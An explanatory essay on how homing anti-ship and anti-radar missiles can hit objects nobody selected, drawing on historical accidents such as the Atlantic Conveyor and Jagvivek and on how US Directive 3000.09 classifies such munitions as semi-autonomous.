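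The delays make the result unsurprising. Position data usually reached the firing ship in less than an hour, down from several hours in the early 1970s, and a flight of 250 nautical miles took about another half hour. In 90 minutes, a ship travelling at 15 metres per second could be anywhere in an area of about 20,600 square kilometres. At a density of one vessel per 500 square kilometres, that area would hold about 41 other vessels. Navy planners narrowed the search by estimating the target's course and speed, and they routed missiles away from known merchant ships. These measures were not enough, and a later U.S. Naval Institute article attributes the missile's short career to the difficulty of identifying and targeting ships at such distances.

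### A seeker's errors are not independent

The 95 per cent figure in the first table assumes that the seeker has the same chance of rejecting any vessel that is not the target. In practice, that chance depends on the type of object. Jacques gives an example with three types, which a munition wrongly attacks 5, 10 and 20 per cent of the time. The average for the mixture he assumes is 10 per cent. But if one munition has already mistaken an object for a target, that object is more likely to be of the type with the highest error rate, so the chance that a second munition also mistakes it for a target rises to 14.5 per cent.

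Using one munition to check another helps less when both are prone to the same errors. Jacques simulated pairs of munitions that attacked only when both had classified an object as a target. In one set of runs with many false targets, the chance of destroying the real one rose from 20 to 49 per cent. His calculation assumes that the two classifications are independent, but identical seekers approaching the same object from the same direction will tend to make the same mistake. He recommends sending them in from different directions, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

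This affects a single missile too. A seeker might achieve its 90 per cent rejection rate by rejecting nearly every fishing boat and yacht while accepting nearly every large ferry. If the other traffic near the selected ship consists of large ferries, the chance at ten minutes that the area holds nothing else the seeker would accept is again close to 60 per cent, rather than 95 per cent.

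## What can people do to keep other objects out of the acquisition area?

Before launch, crews can reduce the risk of hitting something else by learning more about the target and the traffic around it, by limiting where the missile searches, or by holding fire. After launch, they can only redirect or stop the missile, and only if it has a data link. Some safeguards are built into the weapon, but people have to carry out most safeguards themselves for each shot.

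### Finding out more before launch

The crew first have to establish what the target is. If they have mistaken a tanker for a warship, the other safeguards will only help the missile hit the tanker. Work cites an analysis of US operations in Afghanistan in which mistaken identity accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused. People, rather than machines, made most of these mistakes. The figure covers all kinds of attack, but a homing missile does not protect against this error.

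Identifying a ship beyond the horizon takes a sensor that can tell individual ships apart. *OUTLAW SHARK*, Holland's history of the US Navy's early work on long-range targeting, describes one method from the 1970s. Aircraft, surface ships and submarines measured tiny differences between ships' radars so that analysts could match a signal to a particular ship. The method could distinguish sister ships, which a seeker usually cannot do. It worked only if the ship was transmitting and the Navy had measured its radar before.

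The crew also need a recent position, because the area where a ship might be grows roughly with the square of the delay. They can ask a patrol aircraft for a new report just before launch, or send the missile updates in flight if it has a link. Britton, Manchanda and Salmond, in *Close Integration of Weapon and Targeting Sensors*, a 2005 paper for the British defence ministry, point out that an update in flight can come too early, so that the target has time to leave the seeker's search area before the missile gets there, or too late, when the missile has already flown past.

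A sensor that follows the target closely may detect little of what surrounds it, so checking for other traffic is a separate task. Armed forces can ask their own units to report their positions or stay away. Work gives the example of CAPTOR, a 1979 American mine that released a homing torpedo when it detected a submarine. Friendly submarines would know where the minefields were and avoid them. The mine did not attack surface ships, and there was no civilian traffic underwater, so these measures protected nearly everyone else. A navy planning to attack a ship cannot warn a fishing fleet without giving away the attack, so its crews have to find the fishing boats themselves.

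### Limiting the search or holding fire

A crew that cannot clear the whole route can keep the seeker off for most of it. *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006) lists the settings for an attack with Brimstone, a British air-launched missile with a radar seeker: the target's position, the distances at which the search starts and stops, and the distance at which the missile destroys itself. The missile can therefore fly over friendly troops before it begins to search, according to Army Technology, a trade publication. The crew can also restrict it to targets inside a specified area.

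These limits work without a radio link because the missile applies them itself, but they depend on its navigation and on the coordinates someone entered. A limit that excludes a village does not protect a bus that drives from the village into the search area.

When no setting can separate the target from its neighbours, the crew can hold fire. The wartime Allies did this when they kept homing torpedoes out of joint hunts with surface ships. Holding fire requires no technology, but a commander has to accept that the target may escape. This safeguard too fails if the crew do not detect the other traffic in the area.

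An abort link lets operators call off the attack if circumstances change after launch, such as when a ferry approaches the target, provided that someone notices the ferry and the command gets through. Training matters at every stage because crews have to judge the surrounding traffic by what the seeker can distinguish rather than what a lookout could.

### German submarines and their own torpedoes

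German submarine crews had an unusually strong reason to follow such procedures, because their Wren (T5) torpedo could home on their own boat. The torpedo homed on propeller noise. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, gives the frequency as about 24.5 kilohertz, which matched an escort ship travelling at 10 to 18 knots. The common Type VII submarine could reach about 17 knots on the surface, within that range, but less than 8 submerged.

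According to Uboataces, an enthusiasts' site, the torpedo sometimes turned back towards the submarine that had fired it, so crews dived deep immediately after firing. Depth makes a submarine quieter because water pressure suppresses the bubbles that form around a fast propeller and cause much of the noise. As a further safeguard, the warhead armed only after the torpedo had run a minimum distance, which the designers shortened to 250 metres out of necessity. A shorter distance lets a submarine fire at a nearer escort but leaves it less room if the torpedo turns back.

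A wartime order reproduced by the U-boat Archive supports part of this account. It made the officer of the watch responsible for giving permission to fire, and required him to order a crash dive afterwards if the commander was not on the bridge. The torpedo may not have been the reason for diving, since a submarine that had just attacked an escort had good cause to dive anyway. The order is clearer about other German boats, forbidding crews to fire at any submarine in areas where those boats might be operating unless they had definitely identified it as an enemy.

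That rule dealt with mistakes by the crew. It did not protect a German boat that nobody on the bridge knew about if the boat was near the intended target and making the kind of noise the weapon homed on.

### The anti-ship Tomahawk

The US Navy faced the same problem over much greater distances with the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile. Holland explains that the Harpoon relied on a short flight to arrive before the target had moved far. The Tomahawk's designers first planned a range of 140 miles, but Soviet missiles could reach 250, and the project's head, Rear Admiral Walter Locke, extended the range to more than 300 nautical miles. Because the target could move farther during the longer flight, the missile had to search for it on arrival. Locke modelled the search on how American scout bombers looked for Japanese ships at the Battle of Midway.

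In a test in December 1976, the missile flew 175 nautical miles towards the target, then searched for another 173 before finding it. It had no link to a controller. In a busy sea, a missile that searches that far may encounter many other ships before its target.

The Navy tried to solve the problem with better information. In its Outlaw Shark project, a computer combined reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and underwater listening stations into tracks that a ship or submarine could use. In one exercise, a submarine received data as little as six minutes after a sensor had detected the target. But Hess and Holland write in *Before and After OUTLAW SHARK* that across the exercises of the 1970s and early 1980s, reports typically took 20 minutes or more to arrive, and new ones came at most twice an hour. The sensors also missed some of the ships near the target that could have drawn the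 missile away.

*Issues Affecting the Navy's Antiship Cruise Missile Programs* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes the Navy's own evaluation of tests and fleet exercises in 1978. The Navy found that its ability to detect, classify and target ships beyond the horizon was "seriously limited", and that ship identification was especially weak. GAO added that the tests were structured and lacked specific criteria for success, so the results may have been better than a crew could expect in war. It also noted that the Navy was developing tactics for firing several missiles at once. A larger salvo is more likely to hit the target, but it also puts more missiles in the air that could home in on something else.

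GAO recommended a more realistic assessment, and the first missiles entered service the following year. Soon afterwards, a writer in The Submarine Review argued that a submarine's captain should not normally decide alone to fire at a ship 200 miles away, partly because the missile might hit the wrong ship, and that a commander on shore would have more information. Without outside information, the writer thought, the missile was usable only within about 50 miles.

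The same article gives an example of how little evidence could seem sufficient. A coast watcher reports an enemy cruiser leaving port at high speed. A day later, underwater listening stations get a bearing on a fast warship that could be the cruiser. Two days after that, a submarine hears a big, fast warship and fires a missile along a bearing calculated from the two detections, with the seeker on for the whole flight. The article gives the missile a good chance of hitting the cruiser. But nobody in the example confirms that all three reports concern the same ship, or checks what else lies along a line that may be 180 miles long.

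The missile could also use a receiver to detect radar signals characteristic of its target, which Naval Gazing describes as a way to avoid attacking the first ship it met. This could work only if the target was transmitting. Naval Gazing also mentions reports that the receiver recognised only a radar carried by the Soviet Moskva class, which had just two ships.

Accounts differ on why the Navy gave up the missile. The U.S. Naval Institute article on its short career attributes this to poor targeting, but Hess and Holland write that in the mid-1980s a new satellite system largely solved this problem by reporting every ship on the surface, including neutral ones, within seconds. By the time the fleet had all the receivers it needed, the Soviet navy had cut back its distant deployments and the US Navy had converted most of the missiles to attack targets on land.

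Both explanations are plausible. Poor targeting damaged the missile's reputation while it was in service, and its main enemy withdrew before the improved system was fully in place. But Hess had helped define what the Navy needed from such satellites, and outsiders cannot easily check how well the system worked because details of it remain secret. Faster reports before launch also could not solve the whole problem, because the target could still move during the long flight. American submarine doctrine put a high value on staying hidden, which ruled out using aircraft to update the missile on the way.

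Later Tomahawks have a data link. C4ISRNET's *Networking enables Tomahawk to hit moving target* (2015) describes a January 2015 test in which the destroyer USS *Kidd* fired one on a pre-planned course. A surveillance aircraft sent new target information to a control centre in California, which passed it to the missile in flight, and the missile hit a moving ship. DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, reported that the Navy planned to begin developing a new anti-ship version in 2017.

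### Brimstone and the rules of engagement

For Brimstone, telling the target apart from civilian vehicles was harder than finding it. The Royal Air Force wanted a missile that fast jets could fire at massed Soviet armour, with a radar seeker that would find the tanks by itself so that nobody had to hold a laser on each one. In trials during 2005, the year it entered service, 21 of 22 missiles hit. Army Technology describes the seeker as selective enough to attack armoured vehicles and ignore cars and houses.

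In Iraq and Afghanistan, however, the enemy often used ordinary vehicles. According to Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*, a school bus full of children has much the same radar signature as a pickup truck full of insurgents. The missile's ability to ignore cars did not help when the target was a pickup. Limiting the search area would not help either if the bus and the pickup were on the same road.

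The rules of engagement, which set out when forces may use their weapons, required a person to watch the attack until impact. According to Defense Media Network, this made the fire-and-forget missile unusable in those conflicts. FlightGlobal also describes the original seeker as incompatible with the rules, but neither account quotes them. In June 2008, the head of the air force, Air Chief Marshal Sir Glenn Torpy, confirmed a new seeker and said it would provide more capability against current targets. FlightGlobal (2008) reported that the change would put a person "in the loop" and reduce the risk of hitting the wrong thing.

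Engineers added a small laser seeker to the nose of the Brimstone missile and kept its radar. A person could now mark one vehicle with a laser and watch it as the missile approached. FlightGlobal later dated this version's first combat use in Afghanistan to 2008, but its own earlier report said the Tornado jets that carried the missile arrived there only in early 2009, and Army Technology also dates the missile's deployment to 2009. After the new version entered service, FlightGlobal reported that most British Brimstones still had only the original radar seeker. For those missiles, the safeguard was not using them where the rules required laser guidance.

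The fire-and-forget mode returned in Libya in 2011. NATO found a large group of government armoured vehicles near Sebha, and British Tornados fired about two dozen missiles at them in the first such salvo in combat. Each missile used its radar to find a separate target. An early report described seven or eight vehicles on fire and expected the final count to be higher. The missile had the same weakness as in Afghanistan, but this time it was used as designed, against armoured vehicles grouped together. Before firing, someone had to judge that the group included no civilian vehicles that the seeker might accept as targets.

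Britain has therefore kept both methods. MBDA (2025), the missile's maker, lists a laser-only mode, a combined laser and radar mode for fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings, and a fire-and-forget mode. According to Think Defence, the defence ministry said in October 2026 that the latest version was cleared for use on the Protector drone.

Laser guidance requires someone to stay close enough to keep the target in view. Britton and colleagues tried to avoid this in their 2005 paper. They expected rules of engagement to require that a seeker attack the one target a person had nominated, rather than any valid target. Under their method, an aircraft makes a radar image of the area, and software lists the target and the objects around it with their positions and sizes. The missile receives this list before or during its flight. On arrival, its seeker makes its own list, and the missile compares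 the two to find the object most likely to be the nominated target.

This can work even when several vehicles look alike, because the seeker can recognise a truck partly by its position among the others. The software also calculates a confidence level for the match, so commanders could forbid an attack below a certain level. But the seeker has to scan the whole area before choosing, and the comparison becomes less reliable if the seeker detects many objects that are not on the first list. If the vehicles have moved, the missile needs a new list, and therefore a data link.

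### Which safeguards depend on people

Even the safeguards that engineers build into a weapon leave part of the work to the people using it.

| Safeguard | What the weapon can do | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the target | Reject objects that do not match its target profile | Decide what the object is before firing |
| Refreshing the position | Receive updates, if it has a link | Obtain a new report and send it in time |
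| Checking for other traffic | Usually nothing | Find everything nearby that the seeker might accept |
| Setting the switch-on point and limits | Keep to them | Choose them well and enter them correctly |
| Holding fire | Nothing | Accept that the target may escape |
| Aborting | Obey a command, if it has a link | Notice the danger and react in time |
| Training | Nothing | Learn what the seeker can't tell apart |

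Time pressure makes some of these tasks conflict. If a crew spend ten minutes confirming a ship's identity, their information about its position is ten minutes older, unless a sensor has tracked the ship throughout. Pressure also makes identification less reliable. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. This has been attributed to the overload on commanders who were dealing with several apparent threats at once near a commercial air route. Limiting where the missile searches does not help in such a case, because the crew have aimed at the airliner.

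Jamming can stop both updates and abort commands. The limits already stored in the missile still apply, although a missile that navigates by satellite may apply them in the wrong place if the enemy also jams the satellite signal. Under a cautious procedure, the crew would hold fire when they expect to lose the link. If they are allowed to fire anyway, they should judge the shot as though the missile had no link.

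Poor intelligence is harder to guard against because the crew may not recognise it. If a display shows an empty stretch of sea, there may be no ships there, or the sensors may have missed them. In the Outlaw Shark exercises, crews could have checked every report they received and still not known about some of the ships near the target.

These exercises tested whether crews could get the information they needed, not whether they follow procedures in combat. The Brimstone trials counted hits, and the German order records what commanders required rather than what officers did. GAO found that Harpoon training and documentation were still deficient in 1981, six years after the missile was provisionally approved for service, and crews are unlikely to follow procedures they haven't been taught properly. The British restriction on Brimstone is better evidence of restraint, because it kept an expensive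 missile out of use until engineers had changed it. But planners imposed it in advance, whereas a ship's crew under attack may have only minutes to decide whether an unidentified contact near their target is a ferry.

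## When have homing missiles hit something nobody selected?

Armed forces publish little about missiles that went astray, but public records of a handful of accidents suggest what caused them. Another object may have been in the acquisition area from the start, or the target may have moved away before the missile arrived. The missile may have followed a decoy, or lost its lock and then found something else. The crew may also have picked the wrong object before they fired. In that case the missile can hit what they selected, and keeping the acquisition area clear would not have prevented the accident.

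| Incident | What the crew selected | What the missile hit | Likeliest cause | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jagvivek*, 1988 | A target hulk | An Indian freighter | Freighter within the seeker's reach from the start | 1 |
| *Konarak*, 2020 | A practice target | The ship that had put the target in place | Ship too close to the target, or a crew error | 19 |
| *Moonlight*, 2006 | The Israeli corvette *Hanit* | A merchant ship farther out | Missile flew past *Hanit* and kept searching | None reported |
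| *Atlantic Conveyor*, 1982 | Probably the carrier HMS *Hermes* | A container ship in the same force | New lock-on after decoys | 12 |
| Sofia, 1999 | A Yugoslav radar | A house in Bulgaria | Radar stopped transmitting | None |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | An airliner, mistaken for a fighter | The same airliner | Crew error | 290 |
| USS *Gettysburg*, 2024 | A US Navy jet, mistaken for a missile | The same jet | Crew error | None |

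None of these cases clearly involved a target that had moved away. One reason may be that a missile whose target has gone often falls into the sea, and nobody outside the armed forces hears of it.

### Accidents on exercises

On 12 December 1988, an F/A-18 from the carrier USS *Constellation* fired a Harpoon without an explosive warhead at an old hulk north-west of Hawaii. The missile struck the *Jagvivek*, an Indian freighter bound for Singapore, killing a crewman. Deseret News' *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship, killing 1* (1988) quotes the US Navy's explanation that the missile had come close enough to the freighter's path for its seeker to guide on the freighter instead of the hulk.

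A Navy spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the jet launched the missile from beyond visual range of both ships. At the speed and range he gave, the flight lasted less than six minutes. The bystander ship was moving, but the target hulk was stationary, so an old report of the hulk's position can't explain the accident.

To prevent this, the Navy had closed the area to shipping, issuing a notice four days earlier and warnings over marine radio. Its standard practice was also to search the area for ships and aircraft before firing, and the spokesman said he would find it difficult to believe that nobody had done so. Either the search missed a large freighter or someone knew about the ship and misjudged the danger.

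The ship's captain, P.M. Mirchandani, disputed the Navy's claim that he was in restricted waters. In Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988), he says that the missile range gave him a course to steer and later, 40 minutes before the missile hit, told him he was clear of the area. If he was right, the range's staff knew about his ship but failed to notice that it was in danger. A freighter making 12 knots covers about 15 kilometres in 40 minutes, so the all-clear could have been correct when given but out of date when the missile hit. Both accounts come from the day after the accident, when the Navy's investigation had barely begun.

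Iran had a much deadlier accident on 10 May 2020, during an exercise in the Gulf of Oman. An Iranian warship, which press reports identified as the frigate *Jamaran*, fired a missile that hit the support vessel *Konarak*. The Iranian navy said 19 people died and 15 were injured. State television said the *Konarak* had been placing a practice target and had not moved far enough away from it.

Somebody therefore fired before there was enough distance to act as a safeguard. This explanation would fit a seeker that switched on and found two objects close together. It would also fit a crew error, in which the crew aimed at the wrong echo on their display. The official statements don't settle which of these happened.

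A navy should find it easiest to keep an acquisition area clear during an exercise, because it controls the area, knows where its own ships are, and can wait to fire.

### The merchant ship off Lebanon

On the evening of 14 July 2006, Hezbollah fired at least two radar-guided missiles from the Lebanese coast at the *Hanit*, an Israeli corvette about 16 kilometres offshore. One hit the corvette and killed four of its crew. Another sank the *Moonlight*, a Cambodian-registered merchant ship. Rescuers picked up the merchant ship's 12 Egyptian crew members. The Jerusalem Post's *Sailor killed, three missing as Hizbullah, helped by Iran, fires missile* quotes an Israeli admiral who put the merchant ship 60 kilometres from the coast.

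U.S. Naval Institute (2006) reported an early theory about how a missile meant for the corvette hit the merchant ship, which was much farther out. According to the theory, Hezbollah deliberately fired the first missile high to distract the corvette's defences, and this missile went on to hit the merchant ship. Carlson rejects the theory in *Attack on INS Hanit*. He argues that both missiles were C-802s, a Chinese design that Iran copied as the Noor, and that this type cannot fly a high course once its booster has burned out.

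Carlson's own explanation depends on the short range. The booster lifts the missile to about 250 metres, and it then has to descend to a cruising height of 20 or 30 metres. The *Hanit* was barely beyond the missile's stated minimum range of 15 kilometres. One missile apparently did not descend in time for its seeker to acquire the corvette, whose shape also returned a weak radar echo. It passed over the ship, continued out to sea and locked on to the *Moonlight*.

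Carlson works from photographs, a crewman's recollection and the missile's published specifications, not from Israeli or Hezbollah records, and he describes the overflight as apparent rather than certain. His explanation is still the better one, because it requires only one type of missile and no elaborate plan. He also suggests that the other missile hit its target because it homed on a large crane on the corvette's stern, which probably reflected radar much more strongly than the rest of the ship.

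On this account, the seeker failed to detect the selected ship, although the ship had not moved away and no decoy was involved. The seeker then kept searching, in an area where there was a second ship. Reports place the *Moonlight* 35 to 70 kilometres offshore, so the missile flew about 20 to 55 kilometres past the corvette, which would have taken one to three minutes.

A search limit that made the missile destroy itself soon after passing the corvette's expected position would have protected the merchant ship. Brimstone crews can set such a limit, but no public source shows whether Hezbollah's crew could have, or whether they checked for merchant ships farther out.

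### The *Atlantic Conveyor*

The best documented wartime case is the loss of the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship Britain had taken over to carry aircraft and stores in the Falklands War. On 25 May 1982, two Argentine naval jets attacked the British carrier group with Exocets, French anti-ship missiles that fly low over the sea and turn on their own radar near the target. Both missiles hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*. Twelve men died, three on board and nine after entering the water, according to Think Defence.

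Brooks (2022), who was an officer on the ship, reconstructs the attack in *Was the "Atlantic conveyor" sacrificed to save the British from defeat?* from ships' logs, declassified papers and correspondence with witnesses. The Argentines had estimated the carriers' position from radar tracks of Harriers flying home. The pilots approached at low level and climbed twice to use their own radar. On the second climb they detected two large ships behind a small one and selected the largest.

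Brooks concludes that this was probably HMS *Hermes*, the larger of the two British carriers and the flagship. In the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Falklands*, the catalogue entry for a report sent from *Hermes* that day also describes the missiles as fired at *Hermes*. But Rear Admiral Sandy Woodward, who commanded the group, thought the pilots had fired at the first warship they came across, the frigate HMS *Ambuscade*. *Ambuscade* lay between the jets and *Hermes*, so people on either ship could reasonably have thought the missiles were fired at them.

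By Brooks's figures, the pilots released the missiles within 30 miles of the target, and the seekers would have switched on about five miles from its expected position. At ten miles a minute, the missiles flew for about two and a half minutes before they began to search. A ship at 30 knots moves just over two kilometres in that time. The pilots had themselves detected the ships shortly before firing, so their information was about as recent as a crew could hope for.

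Decoys and crowding led the missiles to a ship nobody had selected. *Ambuscade* fired chaff, clouds of metal strips that reflect radar. Brooks thinks it likely that the missiles briefly locked on to the chaff, flew through it and had to search again. *Hermes*, bow-on and surrounded by its own chaff, was ahead of them, along with the *Atlantic Conveyor*, which had no chaff launchers because nobody had found time to fit them. A lookout on *Hermes* recalled a missile coming straight at the carrier, then suddenly turning aside and hitting the container ship.

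A year later, a defence minister told Parliament that the missiles had failed to acquire a warship and locked on to the *Atlantic Conveyor*, which was at the edge of their search area (Hansard, 1983). He and Brooks agree that the container ship was within the seekers' reach, but differ on whether the missiles had first locked on to *Hermes*, as operators aboard the carrier told their captain at the time.

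A second dispute concerns which way the *Atlantic Conveyor* was pointing. The British had agreed that it and the carriers would turn end-on to approaching Exocets to return a smaller echo. Woodward wrote that the ship's captain, Ian North, had turned to present the stern. But Brooks found in the Board of Inquiry's report that *Hermes* had ordered the ship to turn to port on to a heading of 040 degrees, which would have left it side-on to missiles coming from 310 degrees. He suspects the message was garbled. An order to turn 40 degrees to port would have put the ship on a heading of 130 degrees, with its stern to the missiles.

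The ship may not have completed the turn. In a passage that Think Defence quotes, the Board says the ship was still turning, and passing through a heading of approximately 90 degrees, when the missiles struck. On that heading it was only 40 degrees from stern-on, and probably less when the seekers locked on some seconds earlier. Brooks infers from the smoke and the wind that the ship's heading was close to 040. If the Board was right, the order made less difference than he suggests, and the missiles might have homed on the ship anyway.

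Argentina had no safeguard that could have distinguished the container ship from the carriers. The pilots' radar showed large ships but did not identify them, and nobody could redirect the missiles after launch. The British decoys protected the ships that had them, but a decoyed missile can go on to search for another target, which endangers undefended ships nearby. Woodward drew this lesson in his diary after the attack: "Using merchant vessels as spare targets probably not such a good idea". He told Brooks that he would never have authorised turning the ship towards danger, and other witnesses agreed, though some readers have taken the diary line as a hint that he sacrificed it.

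If the Argentine pilots chose *Hermes*, the missiles hit a ship nobody had selected. But the minister described the whole carrier battle group as the target, and the ship the missiles hit, which was full of helicopters and cluster bombs, was arguably part of that group.

Argentina tried again on 30 May with its last air-launched Exocet. The Royal Naval Association's *30 May* recounts that a pilot released the missile about 20 miles from the carriers, but its radar picked up the frigate HMS *Avenger*. The seeker had again found a ship other than a carrier, but this time chaff drew the missile away and it fell into the sea.

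### The house in Sofia

On 28 April 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, a NATO jet fired a HARM that wrecked a house in a suburb of Sofia, Bulgaria, but hurt nobody. NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, said the next day that the pilot had fired in self-defence after a Yugoslav ground radar locked on to the aircraft. According to CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia*, he also said the missile strayed after the radar was turned off.

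The missile lost the signal it was following and came down on the house. The seeker almost certainly didn't home in on the house, because nothing in the reports suggests that the house had a radar transmitter. This failure differs from the Exocets' second search, although both began with a lost lock.

The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb* places the radar near the Bulgarian border. HARM's fallback is to fly on to the radar's stored position, which should have kept the missile in that area. But the house it hit was 30 miles beyond the border according to the article, and 40 according to CBS News. The radar may have gone silent before the seeker had a firm lock, or the stored position may have been badly wrong.

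Analysts who spoke to the newspaper had another theory, that the Yugoslavs may have provoked the shot close to the border and then switched off the radar, leaving the missile to fly on to the end of its range. The newspaper gives no evidence for this, and NATO was still investigating. Yugoslav operators also had an ordinary reason to switch off. According to *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, a study from the research institute RAND, they would transmit for about 20 seconds at a time and then shut down to avoid being hit by a HARM.

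A pilot under threat could hardly have waited for a better moment to fire. Planning was the practical safeguard, because NATO knew that its opponents switched their radars off and that a neutral city was close enough to the border for a missile to reach. HARM got exclusion zones only in a later upgrade.

### When the crew choose wrongly

The crew of the *Vincennes* fired on Iran Air Flight 655 because they believed they were under attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci, presenting the findings of the Navy's inquiry about a month later, placed most of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly near a ship in a gun battle and said the captain had acted reasonably. The inquiry also gave great weight to 12 radio warnings that the airliner did not answer. The Navy was judging its own captain, so its verdict on blame deserves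 some caution, but no one disputes that the crew intended to hit that aircraft.

In the best documented recent case, on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an F/A-18 Super Hornet from USS *Harry S. Truman*, the carrier it was defending from Houthi missiles and drones launched from Yemen. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. The two aviators ejected and survived. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts that they first assumed the cruiser's missile was meant for a Houthi weapon, until the missile turned towards them.

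The Navy released its investigation in December 2025. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the carrier group's staff got their first clear sign of trouble when their lawyer noticed the blue symbols of friendly forces on a track that others had labelled a cruise missile. Then someone said over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread over the following minutes, but nobody gave any orders. The Navy removed the cruiser's captain from command in January 2025.

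The *Gettysburg* case is also relevant to abort links, because people who had good reason to suspect a mistake let minutes pass without giving an order.

### How much the accident record can show

These cases became public largely because they had victims or witnesses whom the armed force responsible did not control. The *Jagvivek* was Indian, the house was in Bulgaria, and the crew of the *Moonlight* were Egyptian. If a missile locks on to the wrong ship and then falls into the sea, as the last Exocet did, the error may be recorded only in a navy's files. An attacker is also unlikely to report hitting a different enemy ship as an error, because it may be glad to claim the hit.

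The record isn't complete enough to calculate a failure rate either. A rate for Harpoon would require knowing how many the US Navy had fired in exercises, as well as the one that hit the *Jagvivek*. Launch counts are rare, but for Kosovo the RAND study reports at least 743 HARMs, well over half of them fired pre-emptively rather than in response to a radar that had just come on. Nobody has published a count of the HARMs that went astray.

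Hansard (1999) comes closest, with a minister's statement that six missiles had fallen in Bulgaria by early June. NATO admitted that five came from its aircraft, and the sixth was believed to be Yugoslav. If all five were HARMs, which the minister did not say, they would be 0.7 per cent of 743, but that figure would leave out any HARM that lost its signal and landed in Serbia. The RAND study mentions more than 30 reported cases of unintended damage during the war, but these cover every kind of NATO weapon and include mistakes in choosing targets.

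Official inquiries are the best sources, but many remain unavailable. A British minister said that the government does not normally publish the reports of boards of inquiry (Hansard, 1984). Researchers can now read a file on the *Atlantic Conveyor* inquiry at the National Archives in London, though not online. The National Archives' *Board of Inquiry into the loss of SS Atlantic Conveyor* lists a volume of witness statements that is still closed.

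Officials' early accounts of an attack may be wrong in ways that suit them. A week after the *Atlantic Conveyor* was hit, the defence ministry told Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, in a secret briefing that the warships' defence had been faultless and that the frigate HMS *Brilliant* had been between *Hermes* and the missiles. Brooks's witnesses put *Brilliant* five miles away, too far to shoot the missiles down. He suggests the ministry wanted to reassure nervous politicians.

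Newspapers and journals make simpler mistakes. Deseret News gives the *Jagvivek*'s length as 250 feet, while the Los Angeles Times gives it as 550 feet. The U.S. Naval Institute dates the attack on the *Hanit* to 21 July 2006, but on 20 July Globes (2006), an Israeli business newspaper, had already reported the findings of an Israeli inquiry into the attack.

Crew errors are also easier to reconstruct than seeker errors. Investigators of the *Gettysburg* shootdown could ask the people involved what they had believed and when. A missile usually destroys itself along with any data it has not transmitted. Brooks had to use what people on nearby ships saw the Exocets do to work out what the missiles' radars had detected.

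## Why does the United States call these munitions semi-autonomous?

The US classification depends on whether a person chose the target. If someone has picked out a particular ship and the missile only has to find it, the Pentagon counts the missile as semi-autonomous, even if nobody can watch or stop it after launch. In Schneider's interview, Horowitz, whose office rewrote the policy, puts fire-and-forget missiles in this category and accepts that nobody supervises or controls them in flight.

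The rule dates from November 2012, when the Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The department revised the directive in January 2023. By 2012 homing missiles had been in service for decades, and defining every missile that finds its own target as autonomous would have put many of them in the category that receives the most scrutiny under the policy. Horowitz describes the same difficulty today, saying that so much autonomy already exists in weapons that it is hard to discuss what AI should not do without including weapons that most supporters of military action consider good.

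### Two definitions that overlap

In the directive's glossary, a weapon system is autonomous if it "can select and engage targets" after activation with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous one is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Some weapons fit both definitions, because the first depends on what the weapon can do and the second on what its users intend. A Harpoon that turns on its radar beyond the horizon and attacks the ship it finds there can arguably select a target, but the crew that launches it intends it to hit a particular ship.

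The review rules settle such cases by intended use. A weapon counts as purely semi-autonomous if nobody intends it to work as an autonomous weapon in any of its modes. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives a modern example, the Altius attack drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. By that account, the drone is semi-autonomous because of how people use it.

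The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided ones. It therefore excludes the laser-guided Hellfire but covers the Longbow, which nobody steers after launch. The exception for mines probably covers CAPTOR too, although CAPTOR released a homing torpedo.

### The clause phrase by phrase

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also includes two kinds of system. One uses automation for jobs such as tracking possible targets, pointing them out to an operator or steering the final approach, as long as the operator still decides what to attack. The other consists of homing munitions, whether "fire and forget" or lock-on-after-launch. They must depend on tactics, techniques and procedures that "maximize the probability" of the selected targets being "the only targets within the seeker's acquisition basket when the seeker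 activates".

The clause covers both "fire and forget" and "lock-on-after-launch" munitions, but its condition makes sense mainly for lock-on-after-launch munitions. A Javelin's seeker is already tracking a tank when the gunner fires, so the gunner does not have to prepare for the seeker to activate later.

A munition qualifies by relying on tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). The clause sets no requirements for the seeker, which need not recognise a ship's class, receive updates or obey an abort command. If two services bought identical missiles and only one wrote procedures for checking the area, only that service's missiles would clearly fit the clause. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to read the manuals and training records. If a crew ignored the manual, the missile would presumably still be semi-autonomous, but the crew would have broken the rules for using it.

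The words "maximize the probability" set a goal but no minimum. In the worked example of a busy sea, a crew with a one-minute-old position has a 99.5 per cent chance that no other vessel is in the area, and a crew with a ten-minute-old position has a 60 per cent chance. If the second crew could have got a fresh report and didn't ask for one, it has not maximized the probability. But if no fresh report was available, 60 per cent may be the best it can do, and the clause does not forbid it to fire. Other rules might forbid it. The directive also requires anyone who authorises or operates these weapons to act "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

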